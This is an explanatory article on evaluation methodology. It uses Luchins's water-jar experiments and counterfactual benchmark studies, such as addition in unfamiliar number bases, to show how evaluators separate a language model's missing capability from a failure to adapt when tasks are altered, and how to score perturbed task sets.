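# Telling a missing capability from a failure to adapt when benchmark tasks are changed

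## Why a failed test has more than one explanation

People who evaluate AI systems often change part of a task that a system can solve and then test it again. If the system now fails, it may lack the skill being tested, or it may have the skill but not apply it under the new conditions. Both problems produce the same wrong answer, but a developer would fix them differently. Psychologists found this ambiguity in people long before anyone tested computers for it. Their best-known example is Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiment, published in 1942.

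### The water-jar experiment

Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water with three unmarked jars, A, B and C, whose capacities they knew. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units, or B − A − 2C.

Luchins and Luchins (1996) print the full series of ten problems in a later report, *Einstellungs-Effekte*. The first five are meant to build a habit, and B − A − 2C solves them all. The next two, called "critical" problems, can be solved by the same method or a shorter one. For instance, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, A − C is enough. The eighth problem has jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The practised method gives 76 − 28 − 6 = 42, which is wrong, but A − C gives 28 − 3 = 25. Psychologists call this the extinction problem because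 it is meant to extinguish the habit. The last two are critical problems that show whether the habit comes back. Participants had two and a half minutes for each problem.

Among 79 Brooklyn College students in Luchins's 1942 study, 82% of the solutions to the first two critical problems used the long method. On the extinction problem, 56% of the students failed. On the last two critical problems, 64% of the solutions still used the long method, even though it had just failed for many of these students. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, quotes a similar figure for a group of college freshmen, 77% on the first two critical problems. In Luchins's control group, which skipped the practice problems, virtually everyone used the short method where one existed.

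The clearest figures for unpractised people on the extinction problem come from a later study, *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009). In it, 81 undergraduates attempted Luchins's critical and extinction problems after 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. With no practice, 95% solved the extinction problem, compared with 43% after 40 practice problems. These percentages correspond to 20 of 21 students and 6 of 14, so the groups were small, and the downward trend across all six conditions only just reached statistical significance. Every student who had done 5 or 10 practice problems solved the extinction problem, whereas more than half of the Brooklyn students in the original study had failed it after five.

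Luchins and his co-author Edith Luchins also found weaker effects in their later groups, where between 6% and 22% of people failed the extinction problem. They suggest several reasons, including that more of the later students were studying technical subjects and that schools had come to rely less on drill. The size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on who takes the test and how they take it. But the problem is easy for people who haven't just worked through the earlier problems, which is what an evaluator needs to know.

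### Missing skill and unused skill

The competence of a system, human or artificial, is what it can do, and its performance is what it does on a given test. Nearly all the Brooklyn students who failed the 28/76/3 problem presumably had the competence to do the subtraction it required. Their failure was an adaptation failure, in which the solver can perform the needed operation but does not apply it when the task has changed. In a capability deficit, the solver cannot perform the operation even when asked plainly and under favourable conditions. A child who has not yet learned to subtract would fail the 28/76/3 problem for that reason, with or without practice. Philosophers disagree about what it means to have a capability, but this working distinction is enough for designing tests.

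Such tests compare two sets of tasks. The neutral set, which supplies the baseline, contains tasks that the solver's usual method can solve. The perturbed set contains matched tasks in which the evaluator has changed a condition, an instruction, a fact or a tool. In Luchins's series, the practice problems serve as the neutral set, and the extinction problem is the only perturbed task.

The comparison between practised and unpractised groups cannot settle the matter for any one student, since one of the 21 unpractised students in the later study failed as well. For an individual, an evaluator needs further checks:

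- A component test examines one needed skill alone, without the setting that invites the usual method. Here the evaluator could simply ask for 28 − 3, or show the student only jars A and C.
- A comprehension check is a simpler question that tests whether the solver has understood the changed condition. It would be worth asking whether a solution has to use all three jars. After five problems that used all three, a student might reasonably have taken that for a rule.
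- A restoring intervention is help that leaves the task the same, such as a hint, a tool, more reasoning or brief training, to see whether success returns.

Luchins tried to restore performance by having some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the critical problems. Over half of them then used the simplest solution, which is decent evidence that they had the skill all along. But in the opening of their 1950 paper, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, Luchins and Luchins judge their various attempts to prevent or weaken the habit "quite ineffective" on the whole. A failed hint therefore doesn't show that the skill is missing, because the hint may have been too weak.

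A failure to adapt need not come from a defect, either. Shulman pointed out that a practised student can finish a critical problem by the long method in a few seconds, and would probably lose time by stopping to look for a shorter one. Binz and Schulz (2022) make a similar argument in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, which reanalyses Luchins's data. In their model, people start with preferences learned from earlier problems and depart from them only as far as the available time makes worthwhile. They report that this is enough to explain all of the observed effects. Keeping to the familiar method saves time on the critical problems but produces errors on the extinction problem. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* summarises later think-aloud studies, which found that people keep starting with the wrong jar even while they are looking for a new solution.

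### From students to language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text. It produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to adapt the model to a particular purpose. Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they generate intermediate working before the final answer, which lets them spend more steps on harder problems. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

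Some researchers have applied Luchins's idea directly to these systems. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) used word puzzles that contain misleading clues. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tested three models on a mathematical dataset and found that worked examples in the prompt raised their scores without changing the number of steps in their solutions. The paper interprets the models' need for several steps, where people need only one, as a sign of mental set. That seems a weak inference, because a habit is easier to identify when it hurts performance, and the paper reports that the extra steps made the models more accurate.

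The jar experiments show how easily a score can hide a habit. In Crooks and McNeil's study, 79 of the 81 students solved both of the early critical problems, but only 24 used the short method on both. Anyone who looked only at right answers would have missed the habit until the extinction problem. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about AI benchmarks, that accuracy on final answers reveals little about how a model reached them.

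An evaluator of language models also lacks Luchins's best control, which was people who had not practised. A model practises during training, on text that outsiders cannot remove and usually cannot inspect. That text may even include test items or their answers, which is called contamination and allows a model to succeed by recall. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this from task contamination, a milder form in which the training data include a benchmark's practice examples but not its test questions. In their example, a model that has seen only three school mathematics questions of a certain style may still have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern.

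Experiments on people have the same problem on a smaller scale. Crooks and McNeil excluded 16 students who had already heard of the water jar puzzle, and Luchins and Luchins suspected that some of their later participants knew it from books. Prior exposure can inflate the baseline in either setting, so a lower score on an altered version may mean only that the original score was too high.

### Four ways to change a task

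A drop in score can mean different things, depending on what the evaluator changed. The examples in this table all start from the problem with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100.

| What changes | Example | What a competent solver should do |
|---|---|---|
| The wording, while the meaning stays the same | "Jars" become "buckets" and "units" become "litres" | Give the same answer |
| The answer, but not the method | The jars hold 14, 163 and 25 and the target is 99 | Apply B − A − 2C to the new numbers |
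| The method | The jars hold 28, 76 and 3 and the target is 25 | Notice that B − A − 2C fails and find A − C |
| The surroundings, during the task | Once the solver has filled B and poured off A, someone swaps the 3-unit jar for a 6-unit one | Notice the swap and pour off C once instead of twice |

A change of wording or numbers that leaves the usual method valid is a neutral edit. If a model's score falls after a neutral edit, a failure to find a new method cannot be the reason, since the old one still works. Contamination is a likelier cause, or a dependence on particular phrasing, or arithmetic that has become harder. A method-changing edit is a change, often small, after which the usual method gives a wrong answer. The 28/76/3 problem is a good one because nothing in its layout distinguishes it from the problems before it. Careful evaluators use both kinds of edit on the same tasks. If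 rewording a problem costs a model as much as changing the method does, the change of method is probably not what did the harm. (Evaluators often express the loss as a share of the baseline score, called relative degradation.)

When the surroundings change, a solver must also keep checking that the plan still fits the situation. In the example, 106 units remain in B at the moment of the swap. A solver who follows the original plan pours off 6 units twice and ends up with 94, even though every step was correct when the solver made the plan. Such changes matter most for robots and for software agents (programs that use tools to carry out a task over many steps).

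### Other reasons for a drop

Some drops in score come from neither a missing capability nor a failure to adapt, and an evaluator has to rule out other causes before choosing between these two.

The altered task may simply be harder. Luchins's design guards against this, because the extinction problem needs one subtraction, while the practice problem with a target of 100 needs three. Many altered benchmarks have no such safeguard. Larger numbers or an extra clause add work, and a new answer format can add an auxiliary task demand, which is something a test requires besides the skill it is meant to measure, such as counting or following a layout. Researchers can address this by matching the two sets for difficulty or by testing solvers without the habit.

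The solver may have misunderstood the instruction. Some of the children whom Luchins told to write "Don't be blind" thought the phrase was a few more words to remember rather than a warning, so we can't conclude that a warning could not help them. A comprehension check would have caught the misunderstanding.

An ambiguous item has more than one reasonable reading. The critical problems would be ambiguous if the instructions did not make clear whether any solution would do or only the shortest. B − A − 2C is correct if any solution will do, but wrong if only the shortest will.

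The answer key may also be wrong or incomplete. The fourth practice problem, with jars of 9, 42 and 6 and a target of 21, has B − A − 2C as its intended solution, but A + 2C also works, and a key that listed only the intended solution would penalise a correct answer. Crooks and McNeil's paper, though careful, at one point gives the long method as A − B − 2C, which would leave a negative amount of water. Nwadike and colleagues cite audits that traced shifts in benchmark scores to ambiguous questions and faulty keys, and note that corrections can change the ranking of models. Perturbed sets seem especially prone to faulty keys, because someone has to work out a new answer for every edit that changes it.

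Finally, a failure may be due to chance. Luchins and Luchins gave the written problems to two groups of 18, allowing one group the usual 150 seconds per problem and the other only 100. One person in the first group failed the extinction problem, compared with four in the second (6% and 22%). With so few people, the difference could be chance, and the groups also came from different colleges. A language model's answers also vary from run to run, because the software usually picks at random among the likely continuations of a text. An evaluator can put the same question to a model many times, each time in a fresh session with no trace of earlier attempts, and count how often it fails. A student can't be retested this way, because someone who has seen that 28 − 3 is 25 will not fail the problem again.

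## How neutral and perturbed task sets are built and scored

Evaluators of language models have no unpractised group for comparison, so they have to build the controls into the tasks. They usually take a set of original items, write altered versions of each, and add simpler questions that test the skills the altered versions require.

### Five kinds of item

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can adapt to a changed rule when it works out due dates. The original items are ordinary questions about loans, which a model can answer by adding the length of the loan to the starting date. The perturbed items add a rule that Sundays don't count. For one loan, the full set might look like this:

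| Item | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A reader borrows a book on Monday 4 March for 14 days. When is it due? | 18 March |
| Neutral edit | A customer hires a suit on Tuesday 9 April for 14 days. When is it due? | 23 April |
| Method-changing edit | A reader borrows a book on Monday 4 March for 14 days, and Sundays do not count. When is it due? | 20 March |
| Comprehension check | Under this rule, does Sunday 10 March count towards the 14 days? | No |
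| Component test | List the dates from Tuesday 5 March onwards, leaving out Sundays. What is the fourteenth? | 20 March |

On the perturbed item the usual method gives 18 March, two days too early.

The original item tests whether the model can do the ordinary task. If it can't, its failure on the changed Sunday version isn't evidence about its ability to adapt.

The neutral edit guards against contamination and sensitivity to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed its answer on 14.9% of them, but it also changed its answer on 14.1% when the researchers kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence instead. The difference was within chance, so the 14.9% figure is not by itself evidence of gender bias. They then reanalysed an earlier medical benchmark against paraphrases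 that changed a similar amount of text, and only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. Using the same procedure, they did find gender bias in a task about people's occupations, so the control does not erase every effect.

Evaluators have used comprehension checks to rule out a misunderstanding, for example in tests of arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases. The check needs a separate session, because a question about Sunday 10 March is also a hint that Sundays matter. Because the check draws attention to the rule, a model that passes it may still overlook the rule when it is one clause in a longer question.

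The component test looks for a capability deficit. Here it leaves out the loan, which is what invites the model to add 14.

It also helps to repeat some items unchanged, since a model's answers can vary even when the item stays the same. *MAWILE* (2026) did this with models that grade other models' work. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict 2.3% of the time on exact repeats and 6.0% of the time on items altered without changing their meaning. More than a third of the apparent sensitivity to wording could therefore be run-to-run variation.

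### Checking the edited items

An evaluator also has to make sure that each edited item has one correct answer and that the answer key contains it. If a short program can solve the task, as it can for due dates, it can also produce the key. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) used this approach for pairs of school mathematics questions in which the answer to one question became a number in the other. The researchers already had each solution as code, so they changed the number in the code to get the new answer. They also kept the final answers about as large as those in the original benchmark, so that bigger numbers would not make the new items harder.

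Other tasks need a judgement about meaning. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, used a language model to generate 5,673 variants of 100 school mathematics problems, then checked them automatically. Depending on the kind of edit, the checks tested whether the original quantities were still there, whether the new text still implied the old, and whether any added sentences were irrelevant. About 79% of the variants passed. Language models did much of the checking, and Golsefid acknowledges that people have not yet validated a sample of the models' decisions.

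In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) instead had human raters write the questions and answers for their benchmark of image and video tasks. A second rater checked every annotation and sent back faulty ones, and the researchers dropped items that raters had flagged as ambiguous. Using people is slower but probably safer, particularly for method-changing edits, where a model that checks the answers may make the same mistake as the model under test.

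Equal difficulty is harder to establish. Golsefid grades most edits by the share of characters that changed, but a clause about Sundays changes few characters and still adds a good deal of work. An evaluator can count the steps in each solution, time people on both versions, or add a neutral item that needs extra work but no new method, such as a loan that runs past the end of a month. None of these is conclusive, because tasks that people find equally hard may not be equally hard for a model. The component test gives more direct evidence because it requires the same model to do all of the extra counting.

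### Two models with the same drop

Now suppose that two models take the full set and get these scores, all of them invented:

| Items | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Neutral edits | 84% | 84% |
| Perturbed | 60% | 60% |
| Comprehension checks | 96% | 96% |
| Component tests | 95% | 62% |

Each model loses 30 points between the original and the perturbed items. Six of those points are lost when only the wording or numbers change, so they have nothing to do with Sundays. The explanation for the other 24 differs between the models.

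Model X interprets the rule correctly and can list dates without Sundays 95% of the time, but gets only 60% of the due dates right. It can evidently do the counting but often doesn't, which points to an adaptation failure. Repeated wrong answers of 18 March would help confirm this, because they would show that X is adding 14 days as usual without applying the rule.

Model Y also interprets the rule correctly, but it fails 38% of the component tests, which contain no cue to add 14, so a capability deficit is enough to explain its perturbed score. Its wrong answers should be more scattered than X's and include 19 or 21 March as well as 18 March. Y might also have X's habit, but this test could not reveal it, because Y would get many of the items wrong even if it identified every Sunday.

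A developer who saw only the 30-point drop might give both models the same extra training. But Y needs practice counting through a calendar, while X would probably gain more from practice noticing when a rule has changed.

### Multiplying the part scores

If a model must both understand the rule and do the counting, its expected score on the perturbed items is the product of its scores on the two parts. For Model Y this is 0.96 × 0.62, or about 60%, which matches its actual score. For Model X it is 0.96 × 0.95, or about 91%, which is 31 points above its actual score. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* scored its paired questions this way and called the difference between the actual score and the product the "reasoning gap".

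For X, 91% is too high. X scores only 84% on neutral edits, where no new rule applies, so it must make some mistakes on full questions that the part tests don't catch. Measured against 84%, the shortfall is 24 points.

The product also depends on two assumptions, which *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out. One is that success on each part is independent, so a model that misunderstands the rule on an item is no more likely than usual to miscount on it. In practice, a confusing item may cause both mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that with two parts, the error in the product is exactly the covariance between them, which measures how much they succeed or fail together. If both failures tend to occur on the same items, the model gets both parts right more often than it would if they were independent, so the product is too low.

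Multiplying the averages can produce a large error. If a model scores 70% on each part, the product is 49%, but the model could pass both parts on anywhere from 40% to 70% of items. The error is small for the two models here because they pass nearly all the comprehension checks. The share of items on which both parts succeed can only be between 91% and 95% for X and between 58% and 62% for Y. An evaluator can avoid the error by counting the items on which a model passes both checks.

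The other assumption is that a model is as likely to succeed at each part inside the full task as on its own. An adaptation failure breaks this assumption, so the comparison can detect one. But a model may also do worse on a full task because it has trouble combining steps, even when it has no habit to overcome.

In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) split 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps and tested six models on each step alone and on the whole problem. Depending on the model, 33% to 48% of the problems were ones where it solved every tested step separately but never the whole, even when given a plan of the steps and all of their answers. Removing problems with suspected grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%. The researchers chose problems that one of the models failed as a whole but could solve in parts, so these percentages are weak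 evidence about mathematics problems in general.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted a step as solved if any of eight attempts was right, which makes the step tests easy to pass. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives the example of a model with a 50% chance of solving each of two parts. In two tries, it has a 56% chance of solving each part at least once, but only a 44% chance of solving both in the same try. The researchers also could not test the final step alone, because its answer is the answer to the whole problem, so some models may have lacked that step. Still, on one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both tested steps in all eight attempts, then failed the whole problem all eight times even when given both answers. Another model solved it six times out of eight with the same help.

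An evaluator can give the model the correct result of an earlier step and measure how much its score improves, instead of multiplying scores. Hu and colleagues tested 12 models this way. On tasks they class as cognitive, average accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.72, so more than half of the errors had come from earlier steps, such as misjudging what was in an image. On spatial and temporal tasks, about three-quarters of the errors remained, which suggests that the models are weak in those skills themselves.

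Help of this kind needs its own control, because a longer and better organised prompt may be useful whatever it contains. In the same study, 10 of the 12 models did better on cognitive tasks when given wrong answers to the earlier steps than when given none. Wang and colleagues controlled for this by also giving models a plan from a different problem. On 38 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had failed, the correct plan led to a solution in 45% of cases and the plan from a different problem in 13%, so most of the benefit came from the plan's content.

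### Scoring paired results

Each perturbed item has a neutral partner, so the evaluator can record what happened to every pair. With 100 pairs, Model X's results might be:

| | Passes perturbed item | Fails perturbed item |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes neutral edit** | 56 | 28 |
| **Fails neutral edit** | 4 | 12 |

Several measures follow from this table:

- The absolute drop is 84 − 60 = 24 points.
- Relative degradation is 24/84, or about 29%.
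- The odds ratio compares successes per failure. The odds are 84 to 16 on neutral edits and 60 to 40 on perturbed items, or 5.25 and 1.5, which gives a ratio of 3.5.
- There is also a paired odds ratio, which divides the items lost by the items gained. Here it is 28/4 = 7.

McNemar's test, from 1947, shows whether a drop is larger than chance would produce. It excludes the 68 pairs with the same result on both versions. If the perturbation made no difference, each of the other 32 would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The usual formula subtracts one from the difference between losses and gains, squares the result, and divides by the total number of losses and gains. This gives (24 − 1)²/32, or about 16.5, and chance would produce a value that large less than once in 10,000 trials.

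The formula is an approximation, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it only when at least 25 pairs changed. For fewer, it calculates the exact coin-toss probability. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 pairs, in which a new method fixes eight items and breaks one. A split at least that uneven would occur in about 4% of sets of nine tosses, so even a gain of 35 percentage points is only modest evidence when it comes from 20 pairs.

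The paired table can also show changes that cancel out. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that find buttons and other elements on a screen. When the researchers changed the visual style, 378 of 4,680 predictions went from right to wrong and 320 went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only about one point, although 15% of the results had changed.

The paper reports no statistically detectable change in accuracy there. McNemar's test on the raw totals would indicate a change (p ≈ 0.03), but those totals pool several models and types of query. Many of the predictions presumably also concern the same screens, which would violate the test's assumption of independence. The same problem arises when an evaluator writes five variants of each of 20 loans, because one confusing loan can spoil five of the 100 items at once. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*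 (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, with all their variants, to estimate uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides formulas for the same purpose.

### Floors and ceilings

The measures can disagree about which model suffered most, especially when scores are close to 0% or 100%. Here are three more invented models:

| Model | Neutral | Perturbed | Absolute drop | Relative degradation | Odds ratio |
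|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 98% | 88% | 10 points | 10% | 6.7 |
| Middling | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 25% | 1.8 |
| Weak | 20% | 12% | 8 points | 40% | 1.8 |

The middling model has the largest absolute drop, the weak model the largest relative degradation and the strong model the largest odds ratio. All three figures are correct. The weak model's absolute drop looks small because it could lose at most 20 points. The strong model went from 2 failures in 100 to 12, a sixfold increase that relative degradation barely reflects. Which measure matters most depends on the use. For someone who plans to run the strong model unsupervised, the increase in failures probably matters most.

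Guessing also puts a floor under scores. On four-option questions, a model that scores 30% can hardly fall below 25%, however badly the perturbation affects it. A ceiling can also hide differences, and a perfect baseline score makes the odds infinite. Since none of these measures is reliable in every case, evaluators should publish both scores and the paired table, from which readers can calculate the other measures.

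A large benchmark may contain far fewer informative items than its size suggests, because individual items have floors and ceilings too. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 exam questions to two pairs of small models, each an older and a newer version, and asked each question ten times. Cacioli had to set aside 52% of the questions for one pair and 67% for the other, because both versions always got them right or both always got them wrong.

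### A drop without any perturbation

Selecting only the items that a model has already solved for perturbation can by itself create a drop in score. The selection seems sensible because a failure on the other items would be weak evidence.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 items and a 50% chance of solving each of another 50. On one run, it should solve 45 of the easier items and 25 of the harder ones. If the evaluator keeps only those 70 items and reruns them unchanged, the model should solve 90% of the 45 and half of the 25, or 53 items, which is about 76% of the 70. The score appears to have fallen 24 points from a perfect baseline, although neither the model nor the items changed. The drop comes mostly from the 25 harder items, which the model solved partly by luck the first time and is unlikely to solve all of again.

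Some published measures are subject to this error. *AutoEvoEval* (2025) reports the share of initially correct answers that stay correct after an edit. For the 100 items above, that share would be 76% even without an edit.

The error can also occur in reverse. Wang and colleagues picked 35 mathematics problems that a model had failed in all four attempts. When they reran each problem eight times with no help, the model solved 16 of the 35 at least once. An evaluator who gave a hint before the second run and had no control group might have credited the hint with those solutions.

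When researchers built a second version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, models scored 11.7 points lower on it than on the original. The researchers had matched the new photographs to the old by how often people agreed with the label, but only about ten people had judged each photograph, so some were included because their ratings were high by chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, collected new ratings and corrected for this error, which left only about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained. They compare the problem to picking out fair coins that have landed heads ten times in a row, which only new tosses can distinguish from two-headed ones.

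To correct for this, an evaluator can use one run to choose the items and fresh runs to measure the baseline on them. Fresh runs are needed even with a stricter filter. If the evaluator kept only items that the model solved five times out of five, the model would still score only about 88% on a fresh run, because a few of the harder items would get through and the model fails even the easier ones one time in ten. Against that fresh baseline, a perturbed score of 88% correctly shows no drop. Scores on neutral edits of the chosen items can also serve as the baseline, provided that the evaluator did not use those scores to choose the items.

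It is simpler still to keep every item and run both versions several times. Golsefid ran each unperturbed problem three times, and Cacioli's ten runs per question show what a single run can miss. In one pair of models, single runs suggested that 329 questions had changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but for 83 of them the ten-run results showed no reliable change. Single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Cacioli was comparing versions of a model rather than versions of a task, but the same problem applies to both. (Some benchmarks go further and count an item as solved only if the model gets it right every time.)

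Evaluators often try to avoid the issue by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. This makes reruns more stable. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 tasks ten times each at temperature zero on three models, and between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks changed result across runs. But trivial rewordings still changed which tasks a model passed, even though its average score hardly moved. A model that answers a task correctly on every rerun may still fail it when someone adds a harmless sentence, so evaluators still need neutral edits at temperature zero.

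A good final check is to run two batches of baseline answers through the whole analysis, treating one as the perturbed set. Any drop must come from chance or from the procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a test of this kind.

### Test settings

Scores also depend on how the evaluator runs the test. In the newsletter post *why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes running a model called gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with various prompts and temperatures. The model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. That range was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test without changes. With 198 questions, chance gives a single run a margin of error of about six points either way, so a small drop on a perturbed set of that size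 means very little.

Settings matter more for software agents, which work through a scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and instructions). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

Epoch AI found that scores varied most between the companies that host open models for customers. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others on the same science questions. Scores were often low because hosts cut answers off early, returned nothing, or rejected requests when too many arrived at once. Epoch AI normally reruns these failed requests, but in this experiment it counted them as wrong answers.

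An evaluator could easily mistake faults like these for a failure to adapt. They might test the neutral set in March and the perturbed set in May, after the host has changed something. Even on the same day, perturbed items tend to need longer working, so a length limit will cut off more of those answers. It makes sense to run the two sets together, with the same settings and host, and to count broken answers separately from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues did this count and found that malformed output caused 30% of the failures for the smaller of their two Llama models, 7% for the larger one and under 1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

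## Addition in an unfamiliar number base

Wu, Qiu and colleagues at MIT and Boston University used several of these controls together in an early study of language models, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They took eleven tasks that models did well, changed a rule or condition in each, measured how far the scores fell, and checked whether the models had understood the change. The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in base 10 and four other bases.

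### Adding 27 and 62 in two bases

Base 10 has ten digits, 0 to 9, and each column is worth ten times the one to its right. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right, so the number after 8 is written 10. In base 9, "27" means two nines and seven ones, or twenty-five.

The steps of addition are the same in both bases, except that a column overflows at ten in one and at nine in the other. Wu and colleagues use 27 + 62 as their example:

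| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand column | 7 and 2 make nine. Write 9. | 7 and 2 make nine. Write 0 and carry 1. |
| Left-hand column | 2 and 6 make eight. Write 8. | 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine. Write 0 and carry 1. |
| Next column | Nothing to write | Write the carried 1. |
| Answer | 89 | 100 |

Converting to base 10 confirms the answer. The base-9 numbers 27 and 62 are 25 and 56 in base 10, and their sum, 81, is written as 100 in base 9. Someone who overlooks the base will answer 89, which can't be right because base 9 has no digit 9.

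Wu and colleagues write a task as a function, f_w(x), where x is the input, such as the pair of numbers to add, and w is the set of conditions, such as the base. They call w a "world". For example, f_10(27, 62) = 89 and f_9(27, 62) = 100. The default world is the set of conditions that are standard in most text, and any variation on it is a counterfactual world. The default items serve as the neutral set and the counterfactual items as the perturbed set.

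Changing w while keeping f the same is a way to find out what a model has learned. In slides about the study, Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned either a general procedure, which takes the base as an input and carries when a column reaches it, or a procedure that works only in base 10. Both produce 89 in base 10, but only the general one produces 100 in base 9. The new base is a method-changing edit for a solver that always carries at ten, but only a different input for one that has the general procedure.

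### The other ten tasks

The remaining tasks apply the same idea to programming, language, space, music and games:

| Task | Default version | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a program's output | Python, which numbers the items in a list from 0 | "ThonPy", an invented variant that numbers them from 1 |
| Write a program | Python | ThonPy |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | English word order | Other orders of subject, verb and object |
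| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises that fit common sense | Premises that contradict it, such as "corgis are reptiles" |
| Give the coordinates of objects in a room | Usual compass directions | Directions swapped, rotated or shuffled |
| Write code that draws an object | Upright | Upside down or on its side |
| Finger a chord on a guitar or ukulele | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned |
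| Name a note in a famous tune | C major | Another key |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped |
| Complete a set of three in the card game SET | Usual rules | The rule for one attribute reversed |

Models usually scored above chance on the counterfactual versions but well below their default scores. In one exception, Google's PaLM-2 located objects better when the researchers swapped north and south. Their default had vertical coordinates increasing downwards, as in most image software. The swap made them increase upwards, as in many programs for drawing graphs, and PaLM-2 may have seen more of those. The default can be hard to identify because researchers who can't inspect the training data have to guess which version a model knows best.

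### How the addition scores fell

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, an early Claude from Anthropic, and the second-largest version of PaLM-2. Each prompt named the base and listed its digits, even in base 10, so the questions differed little except in the base and the numbers. The researchers asked every question with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step", which encourages a model to write out its working.

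All four models did worse outside base 10, and in some cases accuracy dropped from near-perfect to near-zero. GPT-4 was the strongest of the four, but its accuracy fell substantially in the other bases, even with step-by-step prompts. These prompts helped on most tasks but substantially lowered PaLM-2's addition scores in bases 10 and 16.

These gaps are too large to be explained by chance, because the researchers used 1,000 sums in each base, which gives a margin of error of about three points at most. However, they sampled each base separately, so the sums can't be paired to count how many a model got right in one base but wrong in another.

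They also kept only sums whose answer in the new base differs from the answer in base 10. Otherwise a model could ignore the base and still be right. For example, 21 + 32 is 53 in both bases. This filter makes the two sets slightly unequal, because the remaining base 9 sums all have at least one carry, whereas about a quarter of all two-digit sums in base 10 have none. The imbalance probably matters little here, because a model with a near-perfect score in base 10 must also have solved nearly all the sums with a carry.

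All the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so the training data probably contained more examples of them. Familiarity seems to explain the pattern better than the difficulty of the arithmetic itself, which should have made base 16 one of the hardest because it needs six extra digits (the letters A to F).

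Wu and colleagues found a further sign of memorisation when they gave GPT-4 longer numbers to add. Its accuracy fell as the numbers grew from two digits to three and four, but much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. They reason that extra digits should make little difference to a model that remembers the answers.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that has memorized no answers could produce the same pattern. Suppose it adds each column correctly 99% of the time in base 10 and 70% of the time in base 9. It would then get about 98% of two-column sums right in base 10 and 49% in base 9. For four-column sums, the figures would be 96% and 24%. Recall also becomes a less plausible explanation as numbers grow, because there are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers but 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

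Wu and colleagues conclude cautiously that models may have general skills "to an extent" but often also rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer to new conditions. They describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum. They also found that models with higher default scores usually had higher counterfactual scores, so they advise against dismissing ordinary benchmarks.

### What the comprehension check rules out

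To check whether the models understood the number base in the addition task, Wu and colleagues asked them in a separate prompt which number follows a given one. The number after 78 is 79 in base 10 but 80 in base 9.

The test for each base uses 100 numbers that end in the highest digit and 100 that end in 0. The second group is meant to catch a model that carries when it shouldn't. But 71 follows 70 in both base 9 and base 10, so a model that ignored the base would still pass half of the base-9 test. A score of 60% would therefore be only 10 percentage points above what that model would get.

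GPT-4 usually did well on the comprehension checks across the eleven tasks, but the other models did so less consistently, which makes their low scores harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues still count failed checks as signs of dependence on the default, since the same models could answer the simple question in base 10.

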